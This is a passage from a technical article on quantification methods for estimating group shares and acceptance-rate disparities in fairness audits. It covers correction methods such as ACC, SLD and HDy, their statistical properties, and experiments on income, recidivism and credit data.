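In the first round, a and b both equal 1, so the probabilities do not change and the new prevalence is the PCC estimate. PCC is therefore SLD stopped after one round. In later rounds, the prevalence estimate approaches 0.15, and the two probabilities approach their correct values of 0.585 and 0.038.

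SLD is an expectation–maximisation algorithm that searches for the prevalence that makes the target set's features most probable. Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, shows that with two groups there is only one such prevalence if at least one person in the target set has features more common in one group than in the other. A poor starting guess therefore slows SLD but does not change its final estimate.

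### When SLD's probabilities are wrong

Unlike PACC, SLD assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. With the overconfident classifier above, which gives 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.842 and 0.129, SLD estimates a prevalence of 0.194, while PACC still estimates 0.15. SLD treats a probability of 0.95 as much stronger evidence than the label provides, and running more rounds does not correct the error.

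Recalibrating the classifier first does not always help. Moreo and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a standard classifier whose probabilities tend to be well calibrated already. On a collection of 29 two-class datasets, recalibration raised SLD's average error from 0.051 to 0.073. On another two-class task, it lowered the error slightly, from 0.0236 to 0.0233. They suspect that recalibration made already good probabilities worse. A bank with a small auxiliary set has particular reason for caution, because it has few people from whom to learn the recalibration.

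### Matching histograms

ACC summarizes the target set by the share of people with the label, and PACC by the average probability. HDy, which González-Castro and colleagues proposed in 2013, uses the whole distribution of probabilities. The auditor again uses cross-validation to draw one histogram of the probabilities for known members of the group and another for known non-members, then draws a third for the target set. Under prior probability shift, the third histogram must be a mixture of the first two, and the proportion of members in the mixture is the prevalence.

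Suppose that the histograms have only three bins:

| | Below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Non-members | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Target set | 0.610 | 0.215 | 0.175 |

HDy tries different values of the proportion α, mixes the first two rows accordingly, and measures how far the mixture lies from the third. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that do not overlap. For histograms with shares uᵢ and vᵢ in bin i, it is:

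HD = √(1 − Σ √(uᵢvᵢ))

The distance is 0.118 at α = 0.40, 0.025 at α = 0.20, 0 at α = 0.15 and 0.026 at α = 0.10, so HDy returns 0.15. In real samples the distance never reaches exactly 0, and HDy returns the α that minimizes it.

Like PACC, HDy does not need calibrated probabilities, because it compares the classifier's output with its own output on known cases. Its weakness is that the results depend on the number of bins. Differences between members and non-members are lost if there are too few bins, while using too many leaves most bins nearly empty, with heights determined largely by chance. If an auxiliary set contains 200 members of a group, a histogram with 110 bins has fewer than two of them per bin on average. To avoid choosing a number, the original version of HDy runs the method 11 times, with 10 to 110 bins, and returns the median estimate. Moreo and colleagues report that later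 researchers found fewer than 20 bins usually worked best and proposed tuning the number for each dataset.

### Smooth densities for several groups

Moreo and colleagues developed KDEy because histograms lose information when there are more than two groups. Each person then has several probabilities, and the usual extension of HDy draws a separate histogram for each. These histograms do not record which probabilities belonged to the same person. Consider two sets of three people, with their probabilities of belonging to groups A, B and C:

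| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Person 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Person 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |

In both sets, each group's histogram contains the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 once each. The method therefore represents both sets identically, although no person in the first has the same probabilities as anyone in the second. A single joint histogram over all the probabilities would preserve the difference, but Moreo and colleagues calculate that with 28 classes and eight bins per class, it would need more than 23 million bins.

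KDEy replaces the bins with kernel density estimation. It treats each person's probabilities as a point in space and places a small bell curve on it. Averaging the curves for the known members of a group gives a smooth density, d_s, that is high where members are common. In the version of KDEy that did best overall in the tests with several classes, the auditor then looks for the shares α_s, one per group and adding up to 1, that maximise:

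Σᵢ log Σ_s α_s d_s(π(xᵢ))

The outer sum runs over the people in the target set, and π(xᵢ) is person i's full list of probabilities. SLD also estimates the most likely shares, but it takes the evidence about each person from the classifier's probabilities, while KDEy estimates it from how those probabilities are distributed among known members of each group. A consistently overconfident classifier therefore distorts KDEy's estimates less than SLD's. Another version of KDEy keeps the Hellinger distance and estimates it from 10,000 random points, because there is no simple formula for the distance between smooth densities of this kind.

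The auditor still has to choose the bandwidth, which is the width of the bell curves. When Moreo and colleagues changed the bandwidth slightly, the error changed slightly, whereas adding a few bins to a histogram sometimes changed the error abruptly. Standard rules of thumb for the bandwidth did not work well, so the researchers tuned it on samples with known class shares. In an audit, those samples have to come from the same small auxiliary set used to train the classifier.

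### Fisher consistency

A correction should at least give the right answer when it has unlimited data. Statisticians call an estimator Fisher consistent if it returns the true value when applied to a whole population. Tasche defines this property relative to a stated family of populations. An estimator T is Fisher consistent for the family if T(Q) equals the true prevalence in Q for every population Q in it. The most important family here contains all populations that differ from the auxiliary population only by prior probability shift.

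ACC has the property for this family. In a whole population, CC equals pt + (1 − p)f exactly, so the correction returns p as long as t and f differ. Tasche proves that SLD also has the property, and Vaz and colleagues prove it for every ratio estimator, including PACC, whose averages differ between the groups.

A method called CDE-Iterate does not have this property. It resembles SLD but counts the labels that the classifier assigns, uses the count to move the classifier's cut-off, and counts again. If the first count is below the group's share of the training data, the method raises the cut-off. Fewer people then receive the label, and the lower count raises the cut-off further. In earlier experiments, CDE-Iterate had been at least as accurate as ACC, so Tasche tested it on an artificial population with a single feature. The feature follows a bell curve in each group, with the means two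 standard deviations apart, and each group makes up half of the training data. The table gives the estimates for three true prevalences.

| | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole population** | | | |
| CC | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.364 |
| CDE-Iterate, two rounds | 0.072 | 0.113 | 0.299 |
| CDE-Iterate, run to the end | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.239 |
| ACC and SLD | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| **Sample of 10,000** | | | |
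| CDE-Iterate, two rounds | 0.068 | 0.113 | 0.299 |
| ACC | 0.039 | 0.095 | 0.294 |
| SLD | 0.048 | 0.097 | 0.299 |

When CDE-Iterate runs to the end, it estimates the share of a 5% group as zero. After two rounds its estimate happens to be close to the true share, which may explain its good results in earlier experiments. In the sample with a true prevalence of 0.30, two rounds came closer than ACC did. Fisher consistency does not rule out such a result, because it concerns only the estimate for a whole population, and a method that has it can still be far off in a sample of 500 people. Tasche accordingly treats it as a minimum requirement. A method without it may settle on a wrong estimate however much data the auditor collects.

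Methods can also lose Fisher consistency when the population changes in other ways. Tasche constructed a shift in which the features within each group change, but the ratio of each feature's frequency in one group to its frequency in the other stays the same. SLD is still Fisher consistent under this shift because it uses only that ratio. ACC is slightly off, returning 0.291 for a true prevalence of 0.30. When Tasche changed the ratio as well, both methods failed. For a true prevalence of 0.10, ACC returned 0.219 and SLD returned 0.202, even when applied to the whole population.

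### How a weak proxy amplifies noise

ACC divides by t − f, so it also divides any error in the count by t − f. When the features predict group membership well, the error grows only a little. With t = 0.80 and f = 0.10, for example, the division multiplies it by about 1.4. A bank that infers its customers' sex from their income and debts may have a much weaker classifier, such as one that labels 55% of the group and 45% of everyone else as members. In that case t − f is 0.10, and the division multiplies the error by ten.

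The error rates are estimates too, and their errors pass through the same division. When Vaz and colleagues' result for large samples is applied to ACC, the variance is approximately:

[CC(1 − CC)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n₀ + p²t(1 − t)/n₁] / (t − f)²

Here n is the size of the target set, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of members and non-members in the auxiliary set. The first term comes from the count and the other two from the error rates. The table applies the formula to the running example, with a true prevalence of 0.15 and an auxiliary set of 400 members and 600 non-members, and gives standard deviations in percentage points.

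| | t = 0.80, f = 0.10 | t = 0.55, f = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| CC, 1,000 people in the target set | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| ACC, same target set, exact t and f | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| ACC, same target set, estimated t and f | 2.4 | 23.7 |
| ACC, unlimited target set, estimated t and f | 1.5 | 17.7 |

With the weak proxy, a typical error of 24 points is larger than the prevalence. If the bank's survey estimates f at 0.47 instead of 0.45, an ordinary error with 600 non-members, ACC returns (0.465 − 0.47) / (0.55 − 0.47), or about −6%, for a group that makes up 15% of the target set.

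Even with millions of applicants, the bank would still have a typical error of almost 18 points (last row), because the auxiliary set is no larger than before. Vaz and colleagues prove more generally that, under prior probability shift, no method can make its worst-case error vanish if the number of people with known group membership stays fixed. When a group has a small share of the target set, the formula's term for f is usually much larger than its term for t. In the strong-proxy column, it is about twelve times as large. The bank would therefore gain more from surveying additional people outside the group than from finding more of its members, although audits often struggle to find enough members.

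Using a different correction does not avoid the problem. Tasche calculated the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is what SLD computes, for a target set of 100 people and a true prevalence of 0.20. The calculation assumes unlimited training data, so an auditor can expect larger errors. Accuracy in the table is the probability that the classifier scores a random member of the group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

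| Accuracy | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 0.92 | 0.06 |
| nearly 1 | 0.04 |

Even with a perfect classifier, the estimate has an error of 0.04, because the sample has only 100 people. At an accuracy of 0.53, the standard deviation is as large as the entire range of possible answers. For large samples, no unbiased method can do better than maximum likelihood, so these errors reflect how little information the features carry about group membership. The correction removes a poor classifier's bias only by adding noise. This weakens the argument, which Tasche attributes to other researchers, that a poor classifier is good enough for estimating shares because its mistakes can cancel out.

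A bank with a weak proxy may therefore do better without a correction. The simplest alternative is the no-shift baseline, which Fabris and colleagues call the maximum likelihood prevalence estimator (MLPE). It uses the auxiliary set's prevalence as the estimate, without using the target set. In the example, it would give 40% for a group whose share has fallen to 15%, an error of 25 points. ACC with the weak proxy and estimated error rates has a typical error of 24 points, so it is barely better even after an unusually large shift. If the share had fallen from 40% to only 35%, the baseline would be off by 5 points and would usually be more accurate than ACC.

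### Estimates below 0 or above 1

Noise can push ACC outside the range of possible shares. Suppose a group makes up 3% of a population and the bank draws a target set of 200 people from it. With t = 0.80 and f = 0.10, the classifier will label about 12% of them as members on average. But in about 15% of such samples it will label fewer than 10%, the false positive rate, and ACC will return a negative number. The usual remedy is to clip the estimate, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

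Without clipping, the estimate can take almost any value when the measured t and f happen to be nearly equal. Vaz and colleagues show that the unclipped estimator may have infinite variance, but that with clipping the error shrinks as fast as any method could achieve. Clipping also biases estimates for rare groups slightly upward, because it raises negative estimates to zero but leaves overestimates in place. In the example with 200 people, it raises the average estimate from 3.0% to about 3.3%.

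With several groups, the auditor also has to make the shares add up to 1 again after clipping. If the equations give 0.72, 0.33 and −0.05, Vaz and colleagues choose the closest valid set of shares by replacing the negative share with 0 and subtracting 0.025 from each of the others, which gives 0.695, 0.305 and 0. Lipton and colleagues clip for a different reason, because a negative weight in BBSE would reward the retrained classifier for getting cases wrong.

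SLD, HDy and KDEy only consider valid shares, so their estimates stay between 0 and 1, but they can end up at either limit. If the classifier labelled 8% of the target set as group members, ACC would give −0.03 and SLD's estimate would shrink towards 0 with each round. An estimate of 0 means that the sample contains no evidence of group members beyond the expected false positives, though the group may still be present.

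Tasche lists two possible causes of an impossible value besides noise. The auditor may have measured the error rates inaccurately, or the population may have changed in some way other than prior probability shift. For example, if the classifier's false positive rate has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 since the survey, ACC will return negative estimates for small groups even in very large samples. A bank that keeps only the clipped estimate will see a share of 0 and miss the sign of a problem.

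## Turning group prevalence into a disparity estimate

Quantifiers estimate a group's share of a set of people, but demographic disparity compares the acceptance rates of two groups. Fabris and colleagues estimate a group's share twice, once among the people the bank accepted and once among the people it rejected, and then use Bayes' rule to convert these shares into an acceptance rate for the group.

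### From shares to acceptance rates

Let a be the proportion of applicants in the target set whom the bank accepts, which it knows exactly. Let p₁ be the group's share of the accepted applicants and p₀ its share of the rejected ones. The group then makes up ap₁ + (1 − a)p₀ of all applicants, and its acceptance rate is the part of this total that comes from accepted applicants:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) = ap₁ / [ap₁ + (1 − a)p₀]

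The other group's rate has the same form:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = a(1 − p₁) / [a(1 − p₁) + (1 − a)(1 − p₀)]

The disparity is the first rate minus the second. The bank has to estimate only p₁ and p₀.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and the bank accepts 40% of them. The group makes up 15% of the accepted applicants and 35% of the rejected ones, or 60 and 210 people. Its acceptance rate is 60/270, or 0.222. The other group's rate is 340/730, or 0.466, so the disparity is −0.244.

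The bank doesn't know these shares and has to estimate them with a group classifier. If t = 0.80 and f = 0.10 among both accepted and rejected applicants, the estimates are:

| | Share of accepted | Share of rejected | Group's acceptance rate | Other group's acceptance rate | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.222 | 0.466 | −0.244 |
| CC | 0.205 | 0.345 | 0.284 | 0.447 | −0.164 |
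| ACC | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.222 | 0.466 | −0.244 |

CC misses a third of the disparity, even though its estimate of the group's total, 289 people, is only 7% above the true 270. Nearly all of the error is among accepted applicants, where CC counts 82 group members instead of 60. An auditor who checked only the total might think the group classifier was good enough.

Dividing by the group's estimated size can magnify errors in the shares. In the example, estimating the group's share of accepted applicants at 16% instead of 15% moves the disparity by 1.4 points. If a group makes up only 2% of both the accepted and the rejected applicants, the true disparity is zero, but an estimate of 3% for the accepted applicants would put it at about +10 points. Fabris and colleagues found estimation especially difficult for every method when one group made up less than a tenth of the target set.

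In *Measuring Fairness under Unawareness via Quantification*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues use a measure that doesn't require this division. They subtract the group's share of the accepted applicants from its share of the rejected ones, which gives 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 in the example. The measure is zero exactly when the two acceptance rates are equal, but otherwise it also depends on the group's size. If the group were a tenth as large, with the same acceptance rates, the measure would fall from 0.20 to about 0.03. It is therefore a poor way to compare how a large minority and a small one are treated.

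### The procedure step by step

The full procedure uses all three data sets:

1. Train the loan classifier on the classifier training set.
2. Run the loan classifier on the auxiliary set and split that set into accepted and rejected people.
3. Train one quantifier on the accepted part and another on the rejected part.
4. Run the loan classifier on the target set and split it in the same way.
5. Apply the first quantifier to the accepted applicants and the second to the rejected ones.
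6. Smooth the two estimates.
7. Combine them with the formulas above.

The auditor can choose any quantifier for step 3. CC and PCC lead back to the threshold and weighted estimators.

The smoothing in step 6 prevents a division by zero. If p̂ is the quantifier's estimate for the accepted applicants, n is their number in the target set, and q is the group's share of the accepted part of the auxiliary set, the smoothed estimate is:

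(p̂n + q) / (n + 1)

This amounts to adding one imaginary applicant who belongs to the group with probability q, and the auditor does the same for the rejected applicants. The effect is normally negligible with hundreds of applicants, but it matters when a clipped estimator such as ACC returns 0 for both the accepted and the rejected applicants, because the group's acceptance rate would otherwise be 0/0. In the example, if the auxiliary set also had shares of 15% and 35%, smoothing would turn 0/0 into an acceptance rate of 0.30. That figure is not evidence of how the bank treats the group, so an auditor should check the unsmoothed shares before reporting a disparity.

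Step 2 requires the auditor to run the loan classifier on the auxiliary set, which a bank can do but an outsider often cannot. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that many different disparities can fit the same data when one data set contains decisions, another contains group membership, and only proxies connect them. For example, suppose a neighbourhood has 100 applicants, of whom 50 belong to the group and 50 receive loans. Without a data set that records both group membership and loan decisions for the same people, the number of group members with loans could be anything from 0 to 50.

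The procedure extends to several groups if the quantifiers can estimate several shares at once. Fabris and colleagues suggest the variance of the acceptance rates as a summary, in addition to the gap between the highest and lowest rates. An auditor interested in both race and sex can measure the disparity for each separately or treat each combination of the two as a group. A classifier with more than two possible decisions needs one quantifier for each decision.

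### Measures that use true outcomes

Fabris and colleagues prove that other fairness measures also reduce to prevalences if the auditor knows the true outcomes in the target set. Their example is the difference in true positive rates, which is the half of equalized odds that concerns people who would repay. For each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Y = 1) = [Pr(S = s | Y = 1, Ŷ = 1) / Pr(S = s | Y = 1)] × Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1)

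The last factor is the acceptance rate of all good borrowers, which the auditor can calculate without group data. A quantifier has to estimate the other two quantities, the group's share of accepted good borrowers and its share of all good borrowers.

Among the 5,000 applicants in the first example, group S = 1 accounted for 400 of the 2,800 good borrowers the bank accepted and 500 of the 3,500 good borrowers who applied. Both shares are 14.3%, so their ratio is 1. The bank accepted 80% of good borrowers overall, so the group's true positive rate is also 80%.

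Predictive parity works in the same way:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, Ŷ = 1) = [Pr(S = s | Y = 1, Ŷ = 1) / Pr(S = s | Ŷ = 1)] × Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1)

This formula involves only accepted applicants, so a bank can eventually use it, whereas the true positive rate also requires the unknown outcomes of rejected applicants. Both measures require more information in the auxiliary set than demographic disparity does, because to train a quantifier only on accepted people who repaid, the bank needs to know each person's group and whether they repaid.

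### What has to stay the same

SLD, ACC and PACC are reliable under prior probability shift. Because the procedure trains and applies a separate quantifier for each decision, this condition has to hold separately among accepted people and among rejected people. For every group s and decision y, the features must have the same distribution in both data sets:

Pr(X | S = s, Ŷ = y) in the auxiliary set = Pr(X | S = s, Ŷ = y) in the target set

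This can be called the within-decision assumption. Accepted women in the target set must resemble accepted women in the auxiliary set, and likewise for rejected women, accepted men and rejected men. The sizes of these four categories can differ by any amount between the two sets, and so can the disparity.

*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) studies a general version of this assumption. In this version, the features keep their distribution among people who share both a class and the value of some function of the features, such as the bank's decision. Tasche proves that ordinary prior probability shift satisfies the general version for any function, but the reverse is not true. The within-decision assumption is therefore weaker than requiring the distribution of features within each whole group to stay the same.

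Tasche also gives a version of the ACC correction that works separately at each value of the function. It requires the features to contain some information about the class beyond what the function provides. For the bank, t and f must differ among the accepted applicants and among the rejected ones. If nearly all accepted applicants have high incomes, income might distinguish the groups fairly well among all applicants but poorly among the accepted ones. Their correction would then be very noisy.

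### When the old disparity is still right

The within-decision assumption has two consequences, both derived rather than found by experiment. The first concerns ordinary prior probability shift. If the distribution of features within each group stays the same, each group's acceptance rate does too, because the loan classifier's decision depends only on the features. The disparity is therefore unchanged, and the bank can calculate it directly from the auxiliary set.

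Suppose the auxiliary set contains 500 members of the group and 500 other people, with the acceptance rates from the example, 0.222 and 0.466. The group makes up 32% of the accepted people and 59% of the rejected ones. In the target set, its share has fallen to 27% overall, 15% among the accepted and 35% among the rejected. The procedure would estimate these new shares correctly but still arrive at the old disparity of −0.244.

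ACC would also estimate the disparity less precisely than a comparison of acceptance rates in the auxiliary set. With 1,000 people in the target set, t = 0.80 and f = 0.10, the large-sample formula for ACC's variance implies a typical error of about 6 points in the disparity. The typical error from comparing acceptance rates is about 3 points. The bank would still need a quantifier to estimate how many of its applicants belong to the group, but not to measure the disparity.

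The procedure is therefore useful when the features within a group have changed, but the within-decision assumption allows them to change only through the share of members accepted. Suppose the bank accepts everyone with a credit score of at least 600. If the number of members scoring between 600 and 650 doubles, the number scoring above 700 must double too. The numbers below 600 can change by a different factor, but it must be the same for a score of 590 as for a score of 400.

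Few changes in a population over time would affect people just below the bank's cut-off of 600 differently from people just above it. If every member's score rose by 20 points, people who had been just below 600 would move just above it, and the accepted members would include more marginal cases than before. The assumption would then hold only approximately. A change in the proportion of a group who would repay usually violates it too.

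It would hold, for example, if an online tool told people before they applied whether the bank would accept them, and half of the group's members who received a "no" then stayed away, whatever their features. The rejected members who did apply would still resemble those who applied before.

### Why the method suits survey non-response

The second derivation concerns people's willingness to state their group. Suppose the auxiliary set consists of the applicants who answered a voluntary survey, and the target set consists of all applicants. By Bayes' rule, the features of the people who answered are distributed as follows:

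Pr(X | S, Ŷ, answered) = Pr(X | S, Ŷ) × Pr(answered | X, S, Ŷ) / Pr(answered | S, Ŷ)

If willingness to answer depends only on group and decision, the two probabilities of answering are equal and cancel out. The within-decision assumption then holds exactly, however unequal the response rates are. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) similarly describes prior probability shift as the result of selecting observations according to their class. Here, selection also depends on the decision.

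For example, take 10,000 applicants in the same proportions as before. Suppose one in ten rejected members of the group answers the survey, compared with one in five of all other applicants. The respondents are then 120 accepted and 210 rejected members, and 680 accepted and 780 rejected people in the other group. Among respondents, the acceptance rate is 0.364 for members and 0.466 for the other group. The bank would report a disparity of −0.10 when the true figure is −0.244.

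The group makes up 21% of the rejected respondents but 35% of all rejected applicants. Because the rejected members who answered have the same features as those who did not, the error rates measured on the survey also apply to the full set. ACC can then recover the 35%, and the formula gives −0.244 again. The method therefore suits survey non-response more naturally than general change over time.

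US mortgage records contain evidence of this kind of non-response. Dietrich (2001) found that applications from 1993 to 1999 with race recorded led to a loan more often than those without. Applications from Black and Hispanic people may also have been more likely to lack this information. Dietrich concluded that the gaps in denial rates used early in fair-lending examinations might be understated, as the gap is in the example.

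The link between non-disclosure and unsuccessful applications appears in recent data too. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* covers more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. Applicants who did not disclose their race were more likely to leave the process without a loan, even after the analysis controlled for applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood characteristics.

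Excluding loan records without demographic data gives the correct share of loans for each race only if borrowers of every race are equally likely to disclose their race. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a fair-lending group, announced that it would exclude these records when calculating the shares, according to Fortune's *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans* (2025).

In practice, willingness to answer probably depends on more than group and decision. Fortune reports that people who apply for a mortgage in person or by telephone must provide demographic data, while online applicants can opt out. If online applicants are younger and have shorter credit histories, applicants with missing data will differ from those who provided it, even among members of the same group who received the same decision.

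Fabris and colleagues also consider that willingness to answer may depend on both group and true outcome. If people who know they will struggle to repay are less willing to answer, the accepted members who respond will include too many good borrowers, whose features differ from those of bad ones. The assumption then fails too, though the error may be small if the group classifier gives similar outputs for both kinds of borrower.

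### One quantifier or two

Training two quantifiers leaves each with only part of an already small auxiliary set, and the bank has to retrain both whenever it updates the loan classifier. Fabris and colleagues therefore tested a simpler version, which trains one quantifier on the whole auxiliary set and applies it separately to the accepted and rejected applicants. They compared the two versions of PCC, SLD and PACC on US census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

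SLD and PACC became much less accurate with a single quantifier, and their corrections could make the prevalence estimates worse than those from CC. PCC's accuracy changed little, and was slightly better with a single quantifier when the auxiliary set was small. Results on the study's other two data sets were similar.

The within-decision assumption explains this pattern. A single quantifier learns what members of the group look like in general, but accepted members differ from the group as a whole because the bank selected them for their features. The correction therefore uses the wrong error rates for both accepted and rejected applicants, even if the population has not changed.

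Suppose the auxiliary and target sets both have the proportions in the running example, and the group classifier relies partly on income. Accepted members have higher incomes than most of their group, so the classifier correctly labels only 60% of them, compared with 90% of rejected members. It wrongly labels as members 5% of accepted people outside the group and 15% of rejected people outside it. Over the whole auxiliary set, these rates average to t = 0.833 and f = 0.103.

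| | Share of accepted | Share of rejected | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.150 | 0.350 | −0.244 |
| CC | 0.133 | 0.413 | −0.320 |
| PCC, trained on the whole set | 0.155 | 0.347 | −0.233 |
| ACC, error rates from the whole set | 0.040 | 0.423 | −0.467 |
| ACC, separate error rates | 0.150 | 0.350 | −0.244 |

The classifier labels about 13% of the accepted applicants as members. ACC with the overall error rates assumes a false positive rate of 10%, but the true rate among accepted applicants is 5%. It therefore counts most of these labels as false positives and estimates a share of only 4%, which makes the estimated disparity almost twice the true one. SLD would return the same two shares, because the classifier in the example produces only two probabilities. The errors for accepted and rejected applicants cancel out in the group's total, which comes to exactly 27%, so checking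 the total would not reveal them.

PCC does well here because it relies instead on people with the same features having the same probability of belonging to the group, both among all applicants and among those the bank accepted. This condition holds because the decision depends only on the features. Moving from the whole auxiliary set to its accepted part is therefore a covariate shift, and probabilities based on all the features remain correct. The table shows a small error because the example's classifier reduces those features to two probabilities. PCC would still be biased if the group shares had changed since the bank collected the auxiliary set.

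The last row of the table needs separate error rates but only one group classifier. A bank with a small auxiliary set could train the classifier on everyone, then use cross-validation as before to measure t and f separately among accepted and rejected people. Jaenich and colleagues take a similar approach to search results, where each query selects its own set of items. They train the classifier once and learn a new correction for each query, because the correction is much easier to learn.

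## Tests on income, recidivism and credit data

Fabris and colleagues tested the procedure on three public data sets that record everyone's group. They hid the group labels in the target set from the estimators, then compared each estimated disparity with the true one. They made over 700,000 estimates, using six methods (CC, PCC, ACC, PACC, SLD and HDy) and the no-shift baseline.

### The people and the decisions

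| | Adult | COMPAS | CreditCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45,222 | 5,278 | 30,000 |
| Source | US Current Population Survey, March 1994 | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | Customers of a Taiwanese bank, 2005 |
| Group S = 1 | Men (67.5%) | White defendants (39.8%) | Men (39.6%) |
| Group S = 0 | Women | Black defendants | Women |
| Favourable outcome | Income above $50,000 (24.8%) | No new offence within two years (49.8%) | No default in the next month (77.9%) |
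| Features | 84 | 6 | 81 |

Adult and COMPAS are the two most popular data sets in fairness research. COMPAS is named after a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The researchers added CreditCard to represent a bank that audits its own predictions of default. For each data set, they trained a logistic regression classifier to make the decisions, rather than using decisions from a court or a bank. The classifier accepts a person if it predicts the favourable outcome. A positive disparity means the classifier favours men or white defendants.

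The data sets differ in how well their features predict group membership. Adult has the most informative features, even though the researchers removed one called "relationship", whose values "husband" and "wife" reveal almost everyone's sex. COMPAS has only a defendant's age, number of prior crimes, three counts of juvenile offences and the degree of the current charge, which carry little information about race. CreditCard has many more features, but they are weak proxies for sex.

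The researchers split each data set at random into three equal parts with the same mix of groups and outcomes. Each part served in turn as the classifier training set, the auxiliary set and the target set. A full auxiliary set had about 15,000 people for Adult, 10,000 for CreditCard and 1,760 for COMPAS. With five random splits, six ways to assign the roles and ten samples per assignment, most settings produced 300 estimates per method.

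The main measure is the mean absolute error (MAE) of the estimated disparity. An MAE of 0.10 means the estimates are off by 10 percentage points on average, in either direction.

### Five protocols

Each protocol changes one thing and leaves the rest of the data as it was.

| Protocol | What the researchers changed | Problem it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Target-set shift | The groups' shares of accepted or rejected people in the target set | The population changes after the classifier goes into use |
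| Auxiliary-set shift | The same shares in the auxiliary set | Some people are less willing than others to state their group |
| Auxiliary-set size | The number of people in the auxiliary set | Few people state their group at all |
| Skewed training sample | How often group S = 1 and the favourable outcome coincide in the classifier training set | Biased data collection |
| Flipped training labels | The same association, created by altering the recorded outcomes | Inaccurate records of outcomes |

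The target-set protocol varies the share of group S = 1 among either the accepted or the rejected people from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points, with 500 accepted and 500 rejected people in each target set. The auxiliary-set protocol uses the same sample sizes but limits the shares to between 10% and 90% because, as Fabris and colleagues explain, at 0% or 100% one quantifier would have no examples of one of the groups. The size protocol uses five auxiliary sets, from 1,000 people up to the full third of the data.

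The last two protocols keep the auxiliary and target sets alike and change only the audited classifier. If most men in its training data have high incomes and most women do not, the classifier learns to treat signs of being male as signs of a high income, and its disparity grows. Real training data can contain such links for different reasons. Police may patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, so arrest records capture a larger share of the offences there. In health care, an algorithm used across the United States relied on past spending to measure need and so underestimated the needs of African-American patients.

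### When the target population shifts

On Adult, the disparity is about 0.3 in the auxiliary set, and the researchers varied it from −0.7 to 0.9 in the target set. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) for all three data sets, with logistic regression as the group classifier.

| | Adult | COMPAS | CreditCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.382 | 0.541 | 0.345 |
| PCC | 0.299 | 0.337 | 0.325 |
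| ACC | 0.103 | 0.495 | 0.341 |
| PACC | 0.061 | 0.252 | 0.259 |
| SLD | 0.055 | 0.169 | 0.190 |
| HDy | 0.110 | 0.267 | 0.251 |
| No-shift baseline | 0.397 | 0.349 | 0.334 |

The baseline repeats the groups' old shares, so its error roughly equals how far the researchers moved the disparity on average, which is 40 points on Adult. CC barely reduces that error on Adult and makes it much worse on COMPAS. When the share of men among accepted people falls, CC and PCC both overestimate it, and so overestimate the classifier's preference for men.

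On Adult, SLD and PACC remove about 85% of the baseline's error. This is strong evidence that the corrections work when the features predict group membership well and the auxiliary set is large. SLD also has the lowest error on the other two data sets, but its estimates there are often too inaccurate for an audit:

| SLD's estimates | Adult | COMPAS | CreditCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the truth | 84.6% | 38.5% | 33.4% |
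| Within 0.2 of the truth | 98.0% | 66.9% | 60.9% |

On COMPAS, a third of the estimates are off by at least 20 percentage points. In the bank example, where the true disparity is −0.15, an error that large could make the classifier appear to favour the group it disfavours. ACC does worse than the baseline on both COMPAS and CreditCard because the weak proxies amplify its noise.

Fabris and colleagues repeated this protocol with a classifier trained to give both groups similar acceptance rates. Its average disparity was 0.017, compared with 0.158 for the ordinary classifier. CC and PCC again had a large bias, while the errors of ACC, PACC, SLD and HDy stayed low. A company can therefore use the latter four methods to check whether a classifier that was fair in development remains fair after the population changes.

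### When the auxiliary set is skewed

In the auxiliary-set protocol, the target set keeps its natural mix of groups, but the 1,000 people with known group membership are not a representative sample of it.

| | Adult | COMPAS | CreditCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.230 | 0.498 | 0.429 |
| PCC | 0.213 | 0.264 | 0.204 |
| ACC | 0.159 | 0.469 | 0.535 |
| PACC | 0.112 | 0.338 | 0.512 |
| SLD | 0.081 | 0.160 | 0.171 |
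| HDy | 0.219 | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| No-shift baseline | 0.295 | 0.275 | 0.210 |

SLD again has the lowest error on every data set, although on CreditCard it beats the baseline by only 4 points. ACC and PACC have errors of more than 50 points there, so a bank would do far better to make no correction than to use either of them.

Both methods are unbiased in theory under this kind of shift, but they perform poorly here because the auxiliary set is small. They depend on the group classifier's error rates, t and f, which each of the two quantifiers estimates from only 500 people. When one group makes up 10% of those people, the quantifier has 50 examples of that group.

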